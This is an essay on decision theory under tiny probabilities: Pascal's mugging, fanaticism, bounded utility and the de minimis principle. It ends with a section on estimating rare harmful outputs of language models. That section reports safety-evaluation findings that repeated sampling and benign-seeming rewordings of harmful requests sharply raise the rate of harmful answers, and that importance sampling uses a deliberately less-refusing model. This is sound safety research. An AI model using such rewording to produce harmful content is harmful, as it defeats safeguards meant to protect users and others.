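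A familiar objection to giving up transitivity is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where she started, with less money. Beckstead and Thomas do not favour giving up transitivity, although they think their argument should make people take the option more seriously.

Fanaticism has problems of its own. A fanatic can construct a generalised St. Petersburg game that she must rank above every prize it offers, so whatever she won, she would want to swap it for another go. She would also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that is nearly certain, and correct, that infinite value is impossible. It could build a utopia, but it spends almost everything on looking for infinite value because it can't completely rule out finding it.

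### Putting a limit on how bad things can be

Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, solved the original St. Petersburg game in 1738 by arguing that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth exactly $4 to someone with no other money. But the logarithm grows without limit, and in 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that larger prizes can make the expected utility infinite again. This happens if the prize after n tosses is e raised to the power 2ⁿ, because its logarithm is 2ⁿ. Only a utility function with an upper and a lower bound prevents this whatever the prizes are.

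A bounded utility function also produces a cutoff without anyone having to add one. Suppose the badness of n deaths, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

D(n) = n / (n + 10¹⁰)

One death has a badness of about 10⁻¹⁰, and no disaster can have a badness above 1. A harm with a probability below about 10⁻¹⁰ therefore can't outweigh one certain death, however many people it would kill. For 1,000 certain deaths, the cutoff is about 10⁻⁷. The agent still counts every harm, and independence still holds.

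The cutoff depends on facts that seem irrelevant. If a trillion people have already died on a distant planet, total badness is close to its limit, and one more death here adds only about a ten-thousandth as much as it would have otherwise. The cutoff for outweighing one death then falls from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻¹². It is hard to believe that a safety engineer should need to know about deaths on other planets to decide which risks to ignore.

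The bound also distorts choices that involve no small probabilities. In an example adapted from Beckstead and Thomas, the suffering of 10 trillion people is already almost as bad as anything can be under a bounded utility function. One policy makes that many people suffer if a coin lands heads, and gives one person a pleasant day if it lands tails. A rival policy makes 10⁸⁰ people suffer on heads and gives one person two pleasant days on tails. The additional suffering hardly counts, so the extra pleasant day can make the rival policy rank higher. A bound is plausible for how much money is worth to one person, but much less plausible for how much other people's suffering matters.

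### When the evidence is too thin

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, proposes another reason for ignoring some tiny probabilities, which is that people have too little evidence to estimate them precisely. A well-tested model gives the probability that a fair coin lands tails fifty times in a row. But the probability someone assigns to a mugger having magical powers is only a rough opinion about what the world is like, and no evidence they have could tell them whether it should be one in a billion or one in ten billion. Similarly, a carpenter whose ruler has only centimetre marks cannot tell whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 centimetres wide.

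Suppose a mugger asks for a wallet containing $1 and promises $1 billion tomorrow. The owner thinks the chance that he will pay is about one in a billion. But if she keeps the wallet, another mugger might come along and offer $2 billion, and if the chance of that is more than about one in two billion, she should wait for him. Her decision then depends on comparing two probabilities she cannot estimate. Monton calls such probabilities "amorphous" and thinks people should treat them as zero, since no one can work through all the remote possibilities.

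This argument doesn't apply to the St. Petersburg game, where the player knows every probability exactly. It is also less conclusive about the mugger than it may seem, because if the evidence allows any probability from zero to one in 900 million, the owner needs a reason to act as if it were zero. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this difficulty and tests it on an asteroid that is about to destroy the Earth. People could fire a billion missiles, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of knocking it off course, which would give humanity about a 63% chance of survival. If each missile's chance of success were known only to lie somewhere in that range, rounding it down to zero would be reckless, because wasting a missile is far less bad than losing the Earth.

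In the mugger's case, the remote possibilities point in opposite directions, because the owner can think of about as many strange ways to lose by paying as by refusing. Ord and colleagues made the same argument about dropping a pencil. With the asteroid, however, every serious possibility favours firing. So when a dangerous technology has a known way of causing a disaster, thin evidence is a reason to raise a very low estimate of the risk, as it was for the colliders, not to round it down to zero.

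Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, decides which possibilities can be ignored without using a probability threshold. Suppose a warlord is holding back medicine that would save millions of children. In return for some pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would pay her but not the mugger, even if both offers had the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is rare, but it fits what we know about the weather. The mugger's magic from another dimension could work only if our best understanding of the world were badly wrong. Kaczmarek would let people ignore a possibility that occurs only in pictures of the world they hardly believe.

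That matches most people's reaction to the two offers, but it has a serious gap as a safety rule because it lets experts ignore whatever would overturn their understanding. Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth failed because of a source of heat that nobody had yet imagined, and experts who followed this rule would miss errors of that kind.

### The case for fanaticism

Few philosophers have defended fanaticism, and most who did accepted it only because expected value theory requires it. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues for it without assuming that theory. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria for certain or to fund research on far-future computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson admits to a strong intuition in favour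 of preventing the death, but doubts that such intuitions deserve much trust. In one experiment, jurors were equally likely to convict whether the fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of one in 100 or one in a million.

Wilkinson also uses a chain of trades, and adds that people who reject fanaticism may have to reverse their preference between two options when the size of every outcome is multiplied by the same factor. With the badness formula above, one certain death is better than a 60% chance of two, because the expected number of deaths is lower. If both numbers of deaths are multiplied by 100 billion, the gamble becomes the better option, because its expected badness is 0.57 and the badness of the certain deaths is 0.91.

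A stronger argument concerns remote events. Suppose a choice here lies between one certain death and a 20% chance of nine deaths. On a distant planet that nobody here can affect, there is a 20% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of each number from one to eight. Suppose too that the nine deaths here would occur exactly when nobody dies there. Adding the two places together gives these probabilities:

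| Total deaths | With the certain death | With the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| Each number from 2 to 8 | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% |

The gamble is worse, since it moves a tenth of the probability from one death to nine. If deaths on the distant planet are irrelevant to the choice, the gamble must also be worse when we consider this planet alone. Expected value gives the same answer here, but Kosonen's general version of the argument works for any probability. For a one-in-a-trillion gamble, the argument requires just over a trillion possible deaths here and a similarly wide range of possible death tolls far away. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must either deny that the far-worse totals are worse or let the distant planet affect the choice. In Wilkinson's version, the remote events happened in ancient Egypt.

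The principle that remote events are irrelevant has its own problem, which Kosonen reports from work by Russell. Consider a St. Petersburg game that saves 2ⁿ lives and a reduced game that saves one life fewer for each n. The full game is better, so if remote events are irrelevant, a full game in each of two places should be better than a reduced game in each. But the coin flips can be linked so that both pairs save exactly 2ⁿ⁺¹ lives in every case. The full games save 2ⁿ each, while a penny flip determines which reduced game saves one life and which saves 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. The principle therefore contradicts the rule that equal chances of equal totals are equally good. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson maintains that the premises of the argument for fanaticism can still be defended. The contradiction requires infinitely many possible outcomes and that argument does not, although it isn't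 obvious why remote events should matter only in the infinite case.

Someone who is unsure which view is right may not avoid fanaticism either. Suppose she applies expected utility theory to her uncertainty about values, and gives a tiny weight to a view on which harm has no upper limit. Her overall utility function is then a weighted sum that includes an unbounded term, so it is unbounded too. Beckstead and Thomas show that she will usually end up a fanatic, even if she thinks fanaticism is almost certainly wrong. They suggest that this could count against handling moral uncertainty this way.

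Tarsney argues that an outright ban on fanaticism would also fail, because most real choices involve small *changes* in probability rather than small probabilities. A voter might raise a candidate's chance of winning from 40% to very slightly more than 40%. Under a general ban, some sure improvement, perhaps saving 1,000 lives, would always be better than shifting 0.1% of the probability from a terrible outcome to a wonderful one. But a thousand such shifts would replace a certainty of the terrible outcome with a certainty of the wonderful one, while a thousand of the sure improvements would save only a million lives. If the wonderful outcome is good enough, a person who refuses every shift has chosen the worse of two certain outcomes.

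Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should hold that rationality requires neither the fanatical preference nor its opposite. An agent may have no settled preference between a certain modest loss and a tiny chance of catastrophe. This leaves room for Smith's idea that a de minimis risk is one that an agent *may* ignore, but it doesn't set a probability below which the agent may do so.

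## Can a rule for ignoring small probabilities be stated consistently?

An agent who may ignore some tiny probabilities still has to know which ones they are, and how to compare her options once she has ignored them. Smith sets out the simplest rule for doing this, which is the exact form of probability discounting. For each action A, she lists the possible outcomes, drops every outcome with a probability below a threshold t, and works out the expected utility of what is left. The remaining probabilities may add up to less than one, so she divides by their sum:

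V(A) = Σ Pr(O | A) × u(O) / Σ Pr(O | A)

Both sums cover only outcomes with a probability of at least t. Dividing by the sum of the probabilities has the same effect as assuming that none of the dropped outcomes will happen. She then picks the action with the highest V.

The rule handles Pascal's mugger easily. If the probability that he will carry out his threat is below t, V stays the same no matter how many victims he names. But the rule causes problems in more ordinary decisions.

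### Dividing a risk into parts

In Smith's example, a man wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses built in his area at the same time as his has asbestos in the walls. Half of those contain blue asbestos and half brown, and the two are equally harmful. He ignores probabilities below one in 15,000.

Suppose, with invented figures, that hanging the painting is worth 1 to him and breathing asbestos dust is worth −50,000. The expected utility of drilling is about 1 − 5 = −4, so he shouldn't drill. If he lists asbestos as one outcome, its probability is above the threshold and he gets the same answer. But if he lists blue and brown asbestos separately, each has a probability of one in 20,000, which is below the threshold. He ignores both, so V rises to 1 and he drills. Expected utility theory doesn't have this problem, because two risks of one in 20,000 contribute as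 much to the sum as one risk of one in 10,000.

If he tried to avoid the choice by always using the most detailed description available, V would be undefined. Drilling also releases plaster, wood and concrete, and he could distinguish millions of outcomes by the exact amount of each. Every one of them would fall below the threshold, so both sums would be zero. The philosopher Lee-Stronach suggests dropping an outcome only if its probability is low compared with that of some other outcome, so that at least one outcome always remains. Smith points out that if the detailed outcomes are all about equally improbable, none is low compared with the others, and the man ends up ignoring nothing.

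Kosonen considers a less arbitrary method, which treats two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. Blue and brown asbestos then count as one outcome, and the agent considers the risk. But if brown asbestos were very slightly worse than blue, they would count as two outcomes again, and the agent would ignore the risk. Most harms vary in severity. A flood can be 2.31 or 2.32 metres deep, and the deeper one does a little more damage, so an engineer who followed this method could ignore every possible flood.

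### Making an accident worse can improve the score

One option dominates another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens, and better in at least one case. The rule allows someone to choose the dominated option, which is hard to justify. Stefánsson and Lundgren imagine a risk analyst who ranks paints for a playground by their health risks alone. Two paints are identical except that one contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the probability that such a child will use the playground is below the threshold, both paints get the same score. By the same reasoning, the analyst would see no point in even a free safety measure against this risk.

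The obvious repair is to break ties using ordinary expected utility, which favours the harmless paint. An example adapted from Kosonen, who uses prizes instead of losses, shows that this is not enough. A machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and the agent's loss depends on the number and on which of two plans she has chosen:

| Number drawn | Loss under Plan A | Loss under Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | $10 | $10 |
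| 50 | $10 | $100 |
| 51 | $100 | $100 |
| 52–100 | nothing | nothing |

Plan B is never better than Plan A, and it costs $90 more if the machine draws 50. The expected losses are $6.00 for Plan A and $6.90 for Plan B. Now let the threshold be 3%, which is far too high for real use but keeps the arithmetic simple. The $100 loss has a probability of 1% under Plan A and 2% under Plan B, so it drops out of both calculations:

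Plan A: 0.50 × $10 / 0.99 = $5.05

Plan B: 0.49 × $10 / 0.98 = $5.00

Plan B comes out five cents cheaper, so the plans are not tied. The number 50 costs $10 under Plan A, and the agent counts that loss. Under Plan B it costs $100, and she ignores it. Making the accident worse has therefore improved the plan's score. Plan B would still come out ahead if the larger loss were $100 million.

### Risks that nobody adds up

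A threshold can also fail when different people apply it separately. Suppose a new chemical gives each of 100 million people a one-in-10-million chance of dying. They live in a million towns of 100 people, and each town council ignores any risk of a death if its probability is below one in 10,000. The probability of a death in any one town is about one in 100,000, so every council allows the chemical. Across the country, the expected number of deaths is ten, and the chance of at least one is about 99.995%.

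Stefánsson and Lundgren use this kind of case to argue that no threshold makes sense until we specify which people it covers. They quote the philosopher Martin Peterson, who wrote that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible. But in a world of 10²⁰ people, a risk of that size to each person would kill about 100 million.

If the councils apply the threshold town by town, they treat a nearly certain death as negligible. They could avoid this by applying it to the whole population, present and future. But a regulator who did this for one chemical would have to allow for all the others that she and her successors will approve, and nobody can predict those. Stefánsson and Lundgren conclude that a threshold is either unacceptable or unusable.

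Kosonen describes a single act that raises the same problem. Someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit by the falling bullet is negligible. If we consider each person's prospects separately, the shot seems to benefit everybody, but it will probably hit someone. Kosonen concludes that anyone who discounts small probabilities must accept that an act can be better for each person and worse overall.

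An online essay, *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, proposes that people add up small risks and choose a policy for the total. The lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about one in 100, so a driver can decide once to wear a seat belt on every trip, instead of judging whether each trip is dangerous enough to need one. This works well for a driver because she knows roughly how much she will drive. It is harder for a chemical regulator, who doesn't know how many chemicals people will invent.

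### Ignoring states instead of outcomes

The agent made the mistake about Plans A and B because she ignored the number 50 under one plan and counted it under the other. She can avoid this by ignoring improbable *states* of the world. A state is a set of circumstances that fixes the result of every option, and each row of the table is one state. The rows for 50 and 51 each have a probability of 1%, so she drops both rows from both plans. The plans then tie at $5.00, and ordinary expected utility breaks the tie in favour of Plan A.

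But this works only because a single draw decides the loss under both plans. Suppose each plan has its own machine, with the same chance of each loss as before. A state is now a pair of results, one for each plan. Every pair that includes a $100 loss has a probability below 3%, so she drops all of them. In the pairs that remain, Plan A loses $10 with probability 50/99 and Plan B with probability 49/98, so Plan B's expected loss is again five cents lower.

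With three options, her preferences can go round in a circle. In another example adapted from Kosonen, she will lose $1,000 if the machine draws 1, 2 or 3. She can go uninsured, buy full cover for $10, or buy a cheap policy for $1 that pays out on 2 and 3 but not on 1. If she compares the options two at a time, with the same threshold of 3%, she gets these results:

- Full cover beats no insurance. The numbers 1 to 3 form one state with a probability of 3%, which is not below the threshold, so she weighs an expected loss of $30 against a $10 premium.
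- The cheap policy beats full cover. It leaves her unprotected only on the number 1, which she ignores, and it saves her $9.
- No insurance beats the cheap policy. The policy pays on 2 and 3 but not on 1, so these are now two states, with probabilities of 2% and 1%. She ignores both and saves $1.

Whichever option she picks, she prefers another. If she compares all three at once, the numbers 1 to 3 are split into two states, so she ignores both and goes uninsured. But if the insurer withdraws the cheap policy, which she wasn't going to buy, she buys full cover.

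She could instead compare each option separately with a fixed baseline, such as losing nothing. That removes the circularity but brings back the original mistake. Measured against the baseline, the number 50 belongs to a state with a 50% probability under Plan A and to a different state with a 2% probability under Plan B, so she counts it for Plan A and ignores it for Plan B.

### Trimming the best and worst extremes

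Tail discounting uses the order of the outcomes instead of their separate probabilities. The agent arranges the possible outcomes from worst to best, cuts off the worst 3% and the best 3% of the probability, and rescales the rest.

For Plan A, the worst 3% consists of the 1% chance of losing $100 and 2 percentage points of the 50% chance of losing $10. For Plan B, it consists of the 2% chance of losing $100 and 1 percentage point of the 49% chance of losing $10. Either way, a 48% chance of losing $10 remains. Cutting off the best 3% reduces the chance of losing nothing from 49% to 46%, so both plans have an expected loss of

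0.48 × $10 / 0.94 = $5.11

and ordinary expected utility again breaks the tie in favour of Plan A. It makes no difference whether there is one machine or two, because the calculation uses only the probability of each loss.

Tail discounting also prevents the man from making the asbestos risk disappear by dividing it into types. He ignores the worst 1/15,000 of the probability, which leaves 1/10,000 − 1/15,000 = 1/30,000 for asbestos, a third of its real probability, however many types he distinguishes. With the figures used earlier, the value of drilling is about 1 − 1.67 = −0.67, so he still doesn't drill.

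Unfortunately, tail discounting violates the independence axiom, and Kosonen shows how badly. Two contracts both pay $1 if the machine draws a number from 7 to 100. They differ only on the numbers 1 to 6:

| Number drawn | Safe contract | Risky contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | nothing | lose $1 million |
| 4–6 | nothing | gain $1 |
| 7–100 | gain $1 | gain $1 |

(The figures are again adapted to a 3% threshold.) The million-dollar loss is exactly the worst 3% of the risky contract, so once the agent cuts it off, the contract pays $1 for certain. Cutting off the worst 3% of the safe contract removes only half of its chance of paying nothing, so she values it at 0.91/0.94, or about 97 cents. She therefore prefers the risky contract, and would still prefer it if the loss were $1 trillion.

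If someone told her that the number was between 1 and 6, she would much rather have nothing than an even chance of losing $1 million. An insurer can exploit this. Suppose she already holds the risky contract, with the right to cancel it and receive nothing if she learns that the number is 6 or lower. She can foresee that she would use this right, so her contract is equivalent to the safe one, which is worth 97 cents to her. Without the right to cancel, it would be worth $1 to her. She will therefore pay two cents to give up the right, even though she could get the same result for free by never cancelling.

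She could decide at the start never to cancel, and stick to that. But if the number turns out to be 6 or lower, she must knowingly keep an even chance of losing $1 million when she could cancel. Kosonen considers this untenable, and it is hard to disagree.

### Cibinel's dilemma

Tail discounting doesn't always exclude tiny probabilities, either. Suppose there is already a 5% chance, from unrelated causes, of a disaster that would kill 8 billion people, and some activity would raise that chance by one in a billion. The agent cuts off the worst 3%, but 2 percentage points of the disaster's probability remain, so the increase counts in full. After rescaling, it is equivalent to about 8.5 deaths, which outweighs eight certain deaths. With a larger disaster, an even smaller increase would outweigh them, which is fanaticism again. But if the existing chance were only 1%, the agent would ignore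 the increase. Kosonen makes the corresponding point about Pascal's mugger. Someone who already has a fair chance of a reward as large as he promises, perhaps because she thinks she may go to heaven, can't use tail discounting to dismiss his offer.

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that every version of the rule faces difficulties like these. In a raffle with a thousand tickets and a thousand different prizes, for example, every outcome is improbable, but none should be ignored. Anyone who discounts small probabilities needs a procedure that counts those prizes but ignores the mugger's threat. Cibinel argues that any such procedure leads either to fanatical choices as bad as those of expected utility theory or to circular preferences. The disaster illustrates the first problem, and the insurance policies illustrate the second. Cibinel argues that letting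 the threshold vary with the context leads to the same dilemma.

Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion from more general assumptions. An agent who rejects every form of fanaticism must give up at least one of three plausible principles: that preferences don't form a cycle, that a minimal version of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be made better or worse. This holds however the trimming is adjusted.

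This is strong evidence against discounting as a theory of perfect rationality. It doesn't show that expected utility theory is right, since that theory leads to fanaticism if harms have no upper limit. Discounting has substantial drawbacks of its own, although philosophers turned to it because it seemed to avoid fanaticism with few.

### Abnormal events instead of improbable ones

Smith thinks probability is the wrong basis for deciding which risks to ignore. He would drive to the pharmacy to fetch painkillers for a friend's headache, although there is a small chance that he will kill someone on the way. But he would not get them by entering an innocent person in a lottery in which one ticket means death, even if the lottery had so many tickets that it was less likely to kill someone than the drive. If we ignore every risk below some probability, we cannot ignore the risk of the drive and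 still count the smaller risk of the lottery.

Smith's explanation is that a death on the road would be abnormal and a death in the lottery would not. If the drive killed someone, something must have gone wrong to explain it, such as the brakes failing or a pedestrian running into the road. If the machine draws the fatal ticket, no special explanation is needed, because it had to draw some ticket. Smith says an event has a high "normic risk" if, given the agent's evidence, little or no special explanation would be needed for it to happen.

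To build this into a decision rule, Smith gives each event a degree of abnormality, written ab, which is zero for the most normal events and a higher whole number for those that would need more explanation. His central assumption is

ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y)

since explaining either one is enough to explain why "X or Y" is true. The agent ignores outcomes whose abnormality is above a threshold, and weighs the rest by their probabilities as usual.

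This prevents the man from ignoring the whole asbestos risk by splitting it into two types. If a release of asbestos is too normal to ignore, then so is a release of at least one of the types. A more detailed description can still change the result, because the man may be able to ignore the other type, but Smith proves that adding detail beyond a certain level makes no further difference. In the choice between Plans A and B, every number is as normal as any other, so the agent ignores nothing and picks Plan A.

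The same assumption causes a serious problem, which Smith raises himself. An earthquake has damaged a building, and 20 supports hold up its roof. Engineers have tested each support carefully, so it would be abnormal for any one of them to fail. If one does fail, the roof collapses. If each has a 1% chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance of a collapse is about 18%. Yet by the formula above, a collapse is no more normal than the failure of a single support, so someone thinking of moving in could ignore the risk of collapse.

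Smith leaves the problem open. He notes that she could set a stricter threshold for this building, but admits that this may look ad hoc. He adds that the simple probability rule does no better, because she could divide the collapse into outcomes that are each improbable enough to ignore. Tail discounting does better because it counts together all the ways the roof could collapse.

This problem seems decisive for safety rules. Every plane crash calls for an explanation. Under Smith's formula, a crash somewhere in the world this year is only as normal as the most normal single crash that could happen. A regulator who could ignore each possible crash could therefore ignore the possibility of any crash at all, however many flights there were.

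### Objections to the normic rule

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raise three objections in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, and Smith answers each of them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

Their objection from dominance is the same as before. If the only state in which one option does worse is abnormal enough to ignore, the two options get the same score. Smith is willing to accept this, because an agent who may ignore that state may also treat the options as equivalent. But he also offers to break ties using ordinary expected utility. This works better than it did for Plans A and B, because here the agent ignores the same states for every option, so a dominated option can tie with the better one but never beat it.

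Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that the rule lets people ignore harms that are easy to prevent. Diabetes and hypothyroidism are abnormal conditions with effective treatments, and it would be absurd for a doctor to ignore them. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. A patient's symptoms would need explaining if she were healthy, so the doctor can't set the disease aside. But someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may book a holiday without considering that she might have early Lyme disease. If she then finds a tick bite, she may have to consider it.

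The third objection is that the most extreme harms can also be the most abnormal. Lundgren and Stefánsson give the example of building materials that release very high levels of radon. Smith answers that a low average level doesn't make a high one abnormal, since the average alone doesn't mean a high level would need explaining. If the materials had passed a thorough test, a high level would need explaining, and a builder might then ignore the possibility.

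Smith accepts that his rule allows people to ignore some extreme harms, and thinks it should. Suppose a shopper is choosing between two supermarkets, and the route to one passes some diplomatic buildings. She is slightly more likely on that route to hit a car carrying an envoy, wreck urgent peace talks and set off a nuclear war. If she counted this risk, it could outweigh the prices and the length of the drive.

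The replies about Lyme disease and the supermarket are convincing, but the one about radon is less so. Suppose the test misses dangerous levels in one building out of 100. An engineer who regards a missed reading as a malfunction could ignore the danger in every building that passes, but a colleague who regards it as bad luck could not. They agree on all the probabilities, and the rule gives them no clear way to settle the matter. Events that need an explanation also happen. For example, Anthropic's supposedly isolated test machines turned out to be connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between two companies.

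### Cutoffs for people with limited time

Adler argues that cutoffs are justified, if at all, only because policymakers have limited time, information and ability to calculate, and that a perfectly rational policymaker would not need them. He thinks it plausible that some cutoffs are justified for real policymakers, but says that nobody has shown which ones, or even how to find out.

Smith disagrees about the reason. He thinks the shopper may ignore nuclear war, even if counting it would take no time, because counting it could lead her to the wrong supermarket. But Adler's position has an advantage, because a shortcut doesn't have to satisfy every axiom of rational choice. It only has to save enough effort to make up for its mistakes. The exact threshold also matters less. Peterson asked why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of one in a million but not one that is 0.001% larger, and concluded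 that the boundary must be vague. That is awkward in a theory of rationality but less of a problem for a shortcut, since people often use vague rules of thumb.

Stefánsson and Lundgren reply that limited agents can't apply a cutoff properly. If the cutoff has to cover a whole population over time, finding out whether a risk falls below it takes at least as much work as the cutoff was supposed to save. The risk researchers Aven and Seif have since defended the de minimis principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice", and Stefánsson and Lundgren respond in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). Using a cutoff only where the evidence is strong would not answer the original objection because, as Stefánsson and Lundgren had already argued, risks can add up however confident people are about each of them.

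The dominance objection has little force against a cutoff that only decides which risks to study. An official who has no time to investigate the chemical in the playground paint can still choose the paint without it if the price is the same. She would be mistaken only if she concluded that, because the chemical isn't worth studying, the paint containing it is no worse than the alternative.

Accumulation is a more serious problem, but Stefánsson and Lundgren ask for more precision than a shortcut needs. A regulator can't predict every future chemical, but she can set a limit on total expected deaths and deduct a cautious estimate for each chemical she approves. When she reaches the limit, she has to look more closely. The officials who certified Concorde did something similar when they assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions instead of counting them. If that figure is too low for some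 aircraft, someone can count the conditions and correct it.

This method requires someone who keeps the total and has the authority to act on it. The town councils have no one who does either, so Stefánsson and Lundgren's objection succeeds against a cutoff that each council applies alone.

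## How probable are harmful outputs and actions in today's AI systems?

A company that runs a language model could keep a running total of the risk more easily than the town councils could, because every request passes through its own computers. But it would first need to know the probabilities to add. Most safety tests take only one answer, or a few, to each request, and Angell and colleagues measured how much such tests miss.

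Their 313 requests contain no jailbreaks, the tricks of phrasing that people use to get past a model's training. The five models are small ones that anyone can download. For each request the researchers took one answer by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word piece, and then drew 10,000 answers at random. This table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

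| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B went from one request to 56. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when judged on one greedy answer. Llama looks safer than Qwen with fewer than about 1,000 samples per request, but less safe with more.

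These percentages are the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000. A request with a one in 10,000 chance of harm per answer would be counted 63% of the time, so the percentages are not the probability that any one answer is harmful. They also don't describe ordinary use, since few people send requests like these.

The judge, the trained model that scored the answers, may have marked some harmless ones as harmful. If it did this for one harmless answer in 50,000, then with 10,000 answers per request it would flag 18% of requests even if the tested model never misbehaved. That would account for Olmo's entire figure. But such mistakes can't explain the higher figures if the judge misreads harmless answers from all five models about equally often, because Olmo's result limits false alarms to about 18% of requests, far below the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. The judge can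 also miss harmful answers, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable model could produce harm that no current judge would detect.

### Importance sampling

Suppose the true probability of a harmful answer to some request is one in 10,000. An engineer who draws 500 answers has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones, and would then estimate the probability as zero. To measure it to within about 10% of its true value, she would need a million answers, and a person or a program would have to judge each one.

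Importance sampling avoids most of this work. She draws answers from a second model that gives harmful ones often, and then corrects for the difference between the two models. Angell and colleagues made their second model by altering the first so that it refuses less. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered one does. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 if not. After drawing k answers from the altered model, the engineer calculates

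estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

A researcher can calculate an answer's probability under the original model (p) and the altered model (q) by multiplying the probabilities each model assigns to the answer's word pieces. The answer's weight is p/q, so an answer that the altered model gives a thousand times as often as the original has a weight of 1/1000.

In a toy case, the original model has just two harmful answers to a request:

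| Answer | Probability in the original | Probability in the altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 in 100,000 | 30% | 0.0003 |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 0.00005 |

Among 500 answers from the altered model, she should expect about 150 copies of A and 100 of B, so the estimate is

(150 × 0.0003 + 100 × 0.00005) / 500 = 0.0001

which is correct. Chance would typically move this estimate by about 6%. To get the same precision from the original model, she would have to draw nearly three million answers.

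Real answers vary far more than A and B, so the saving is smaller. Angell and colleagues found that their method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

The estimates are right on average, but a typical one can still be much too low. Suppose the original model also gives a harmful answer C with probability one in 1,000, and the alteration happens to reduce that to one in a million. The true total is now 11 in 10,000. But in 1,999 out of 2,000 batches of 500 answers, C never appears and the estimate stays near one in 10,000. In the remaining batch, C appears once with a weight of 1,000, and the estimate is about 2, even though a probability can't exceed 1. An engineer who has only one batch will therefore almost always underestimate the total.

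To make such gaps less likely, Angell and colleagues tried many versions of the altered model and kept the one that best matched the original model's harmful answers. They compared the estimates with direct samples of 10,000 answers, and for most requests the two agreed. They had to leave out the requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, so the comparison only checks the estimates for probabilities down to about one in 10,000.

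They also tried the method on harmless requests that were likely to draw a bad answer. Twenty could lead the model to flatter the user by agreeing, and another 20 could lead it to make up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling for any number of answers, and it helped most with flattery, which was rarer. Bad answers to a typical harmless question would have been too rare for them to check the estimate.

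The method needs access to the model's internal workings, which the company that trained it has and outsiders usually don't. Angell and colleagues tested single questions on models that answer without reasoning first. They describe how to extend the formula to long conversations and to models that reason, but haven't tried doing so.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt a technique that physicists use to simulate rare events. Their program repeatedly rewrites the end of a text, keeps changes in a way that favours unusual results, and then corrects for that bias, so nobody has to build an unsafe model. They tested it by estimating how often a tiny model that writes children's stories produces one that is very hard to read, which is very different from measuring harm.

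### The same request in other words

All these estimates are for one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model made by the company xAI, rewrite each request in 25 ways. It refused for four of them, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewordings. The rewordings were not attempts to trick the models, and they generally meant the same as the originals, yet many of them changed the estimated probability of harm by several powers of ten. The table shows two requests that the researchers picked at random, one for ways to demean a person and one for ways to spread prejudice:

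| Request | Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning a person | Phi-4 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.15% |
| Demeaning a person | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.14% |
| Demeaning a person | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Spreading prejudice | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% |
| Spreading prejudice | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 28% |
| Spreading prejudice | Qwen2.5-7B | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 45% |

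In the first row the probability rises from 5 in 10¹² to 1.5 in 1,000, a factor of 300 million.

Direct sampling supports the high figures. The researchers took 100 of the requests and sampled 100 answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in the original wording and to 61% in the worst rewording. For Phi-4 the share rose from 5% to 31%, and for Qwen2.5-7B from 17% to 64%.

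Nobody can check the low figures this way, because at 5 in 10¹² a tester would have to draw about 200 billion answers from Phi-4 to expect a single harmful one. Ten thousand harmless answers rule out only probabilities above about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If the altered model rarely gives some kind of harmful answer, like C in the toy case, the estimate will be too low and nothing in the data will reveal it. Qwen's zero means only that the judge found no harmful answer in the sample. The factor of 300 million could therefore be far off, but the wording almost certainly makes a very large difference.

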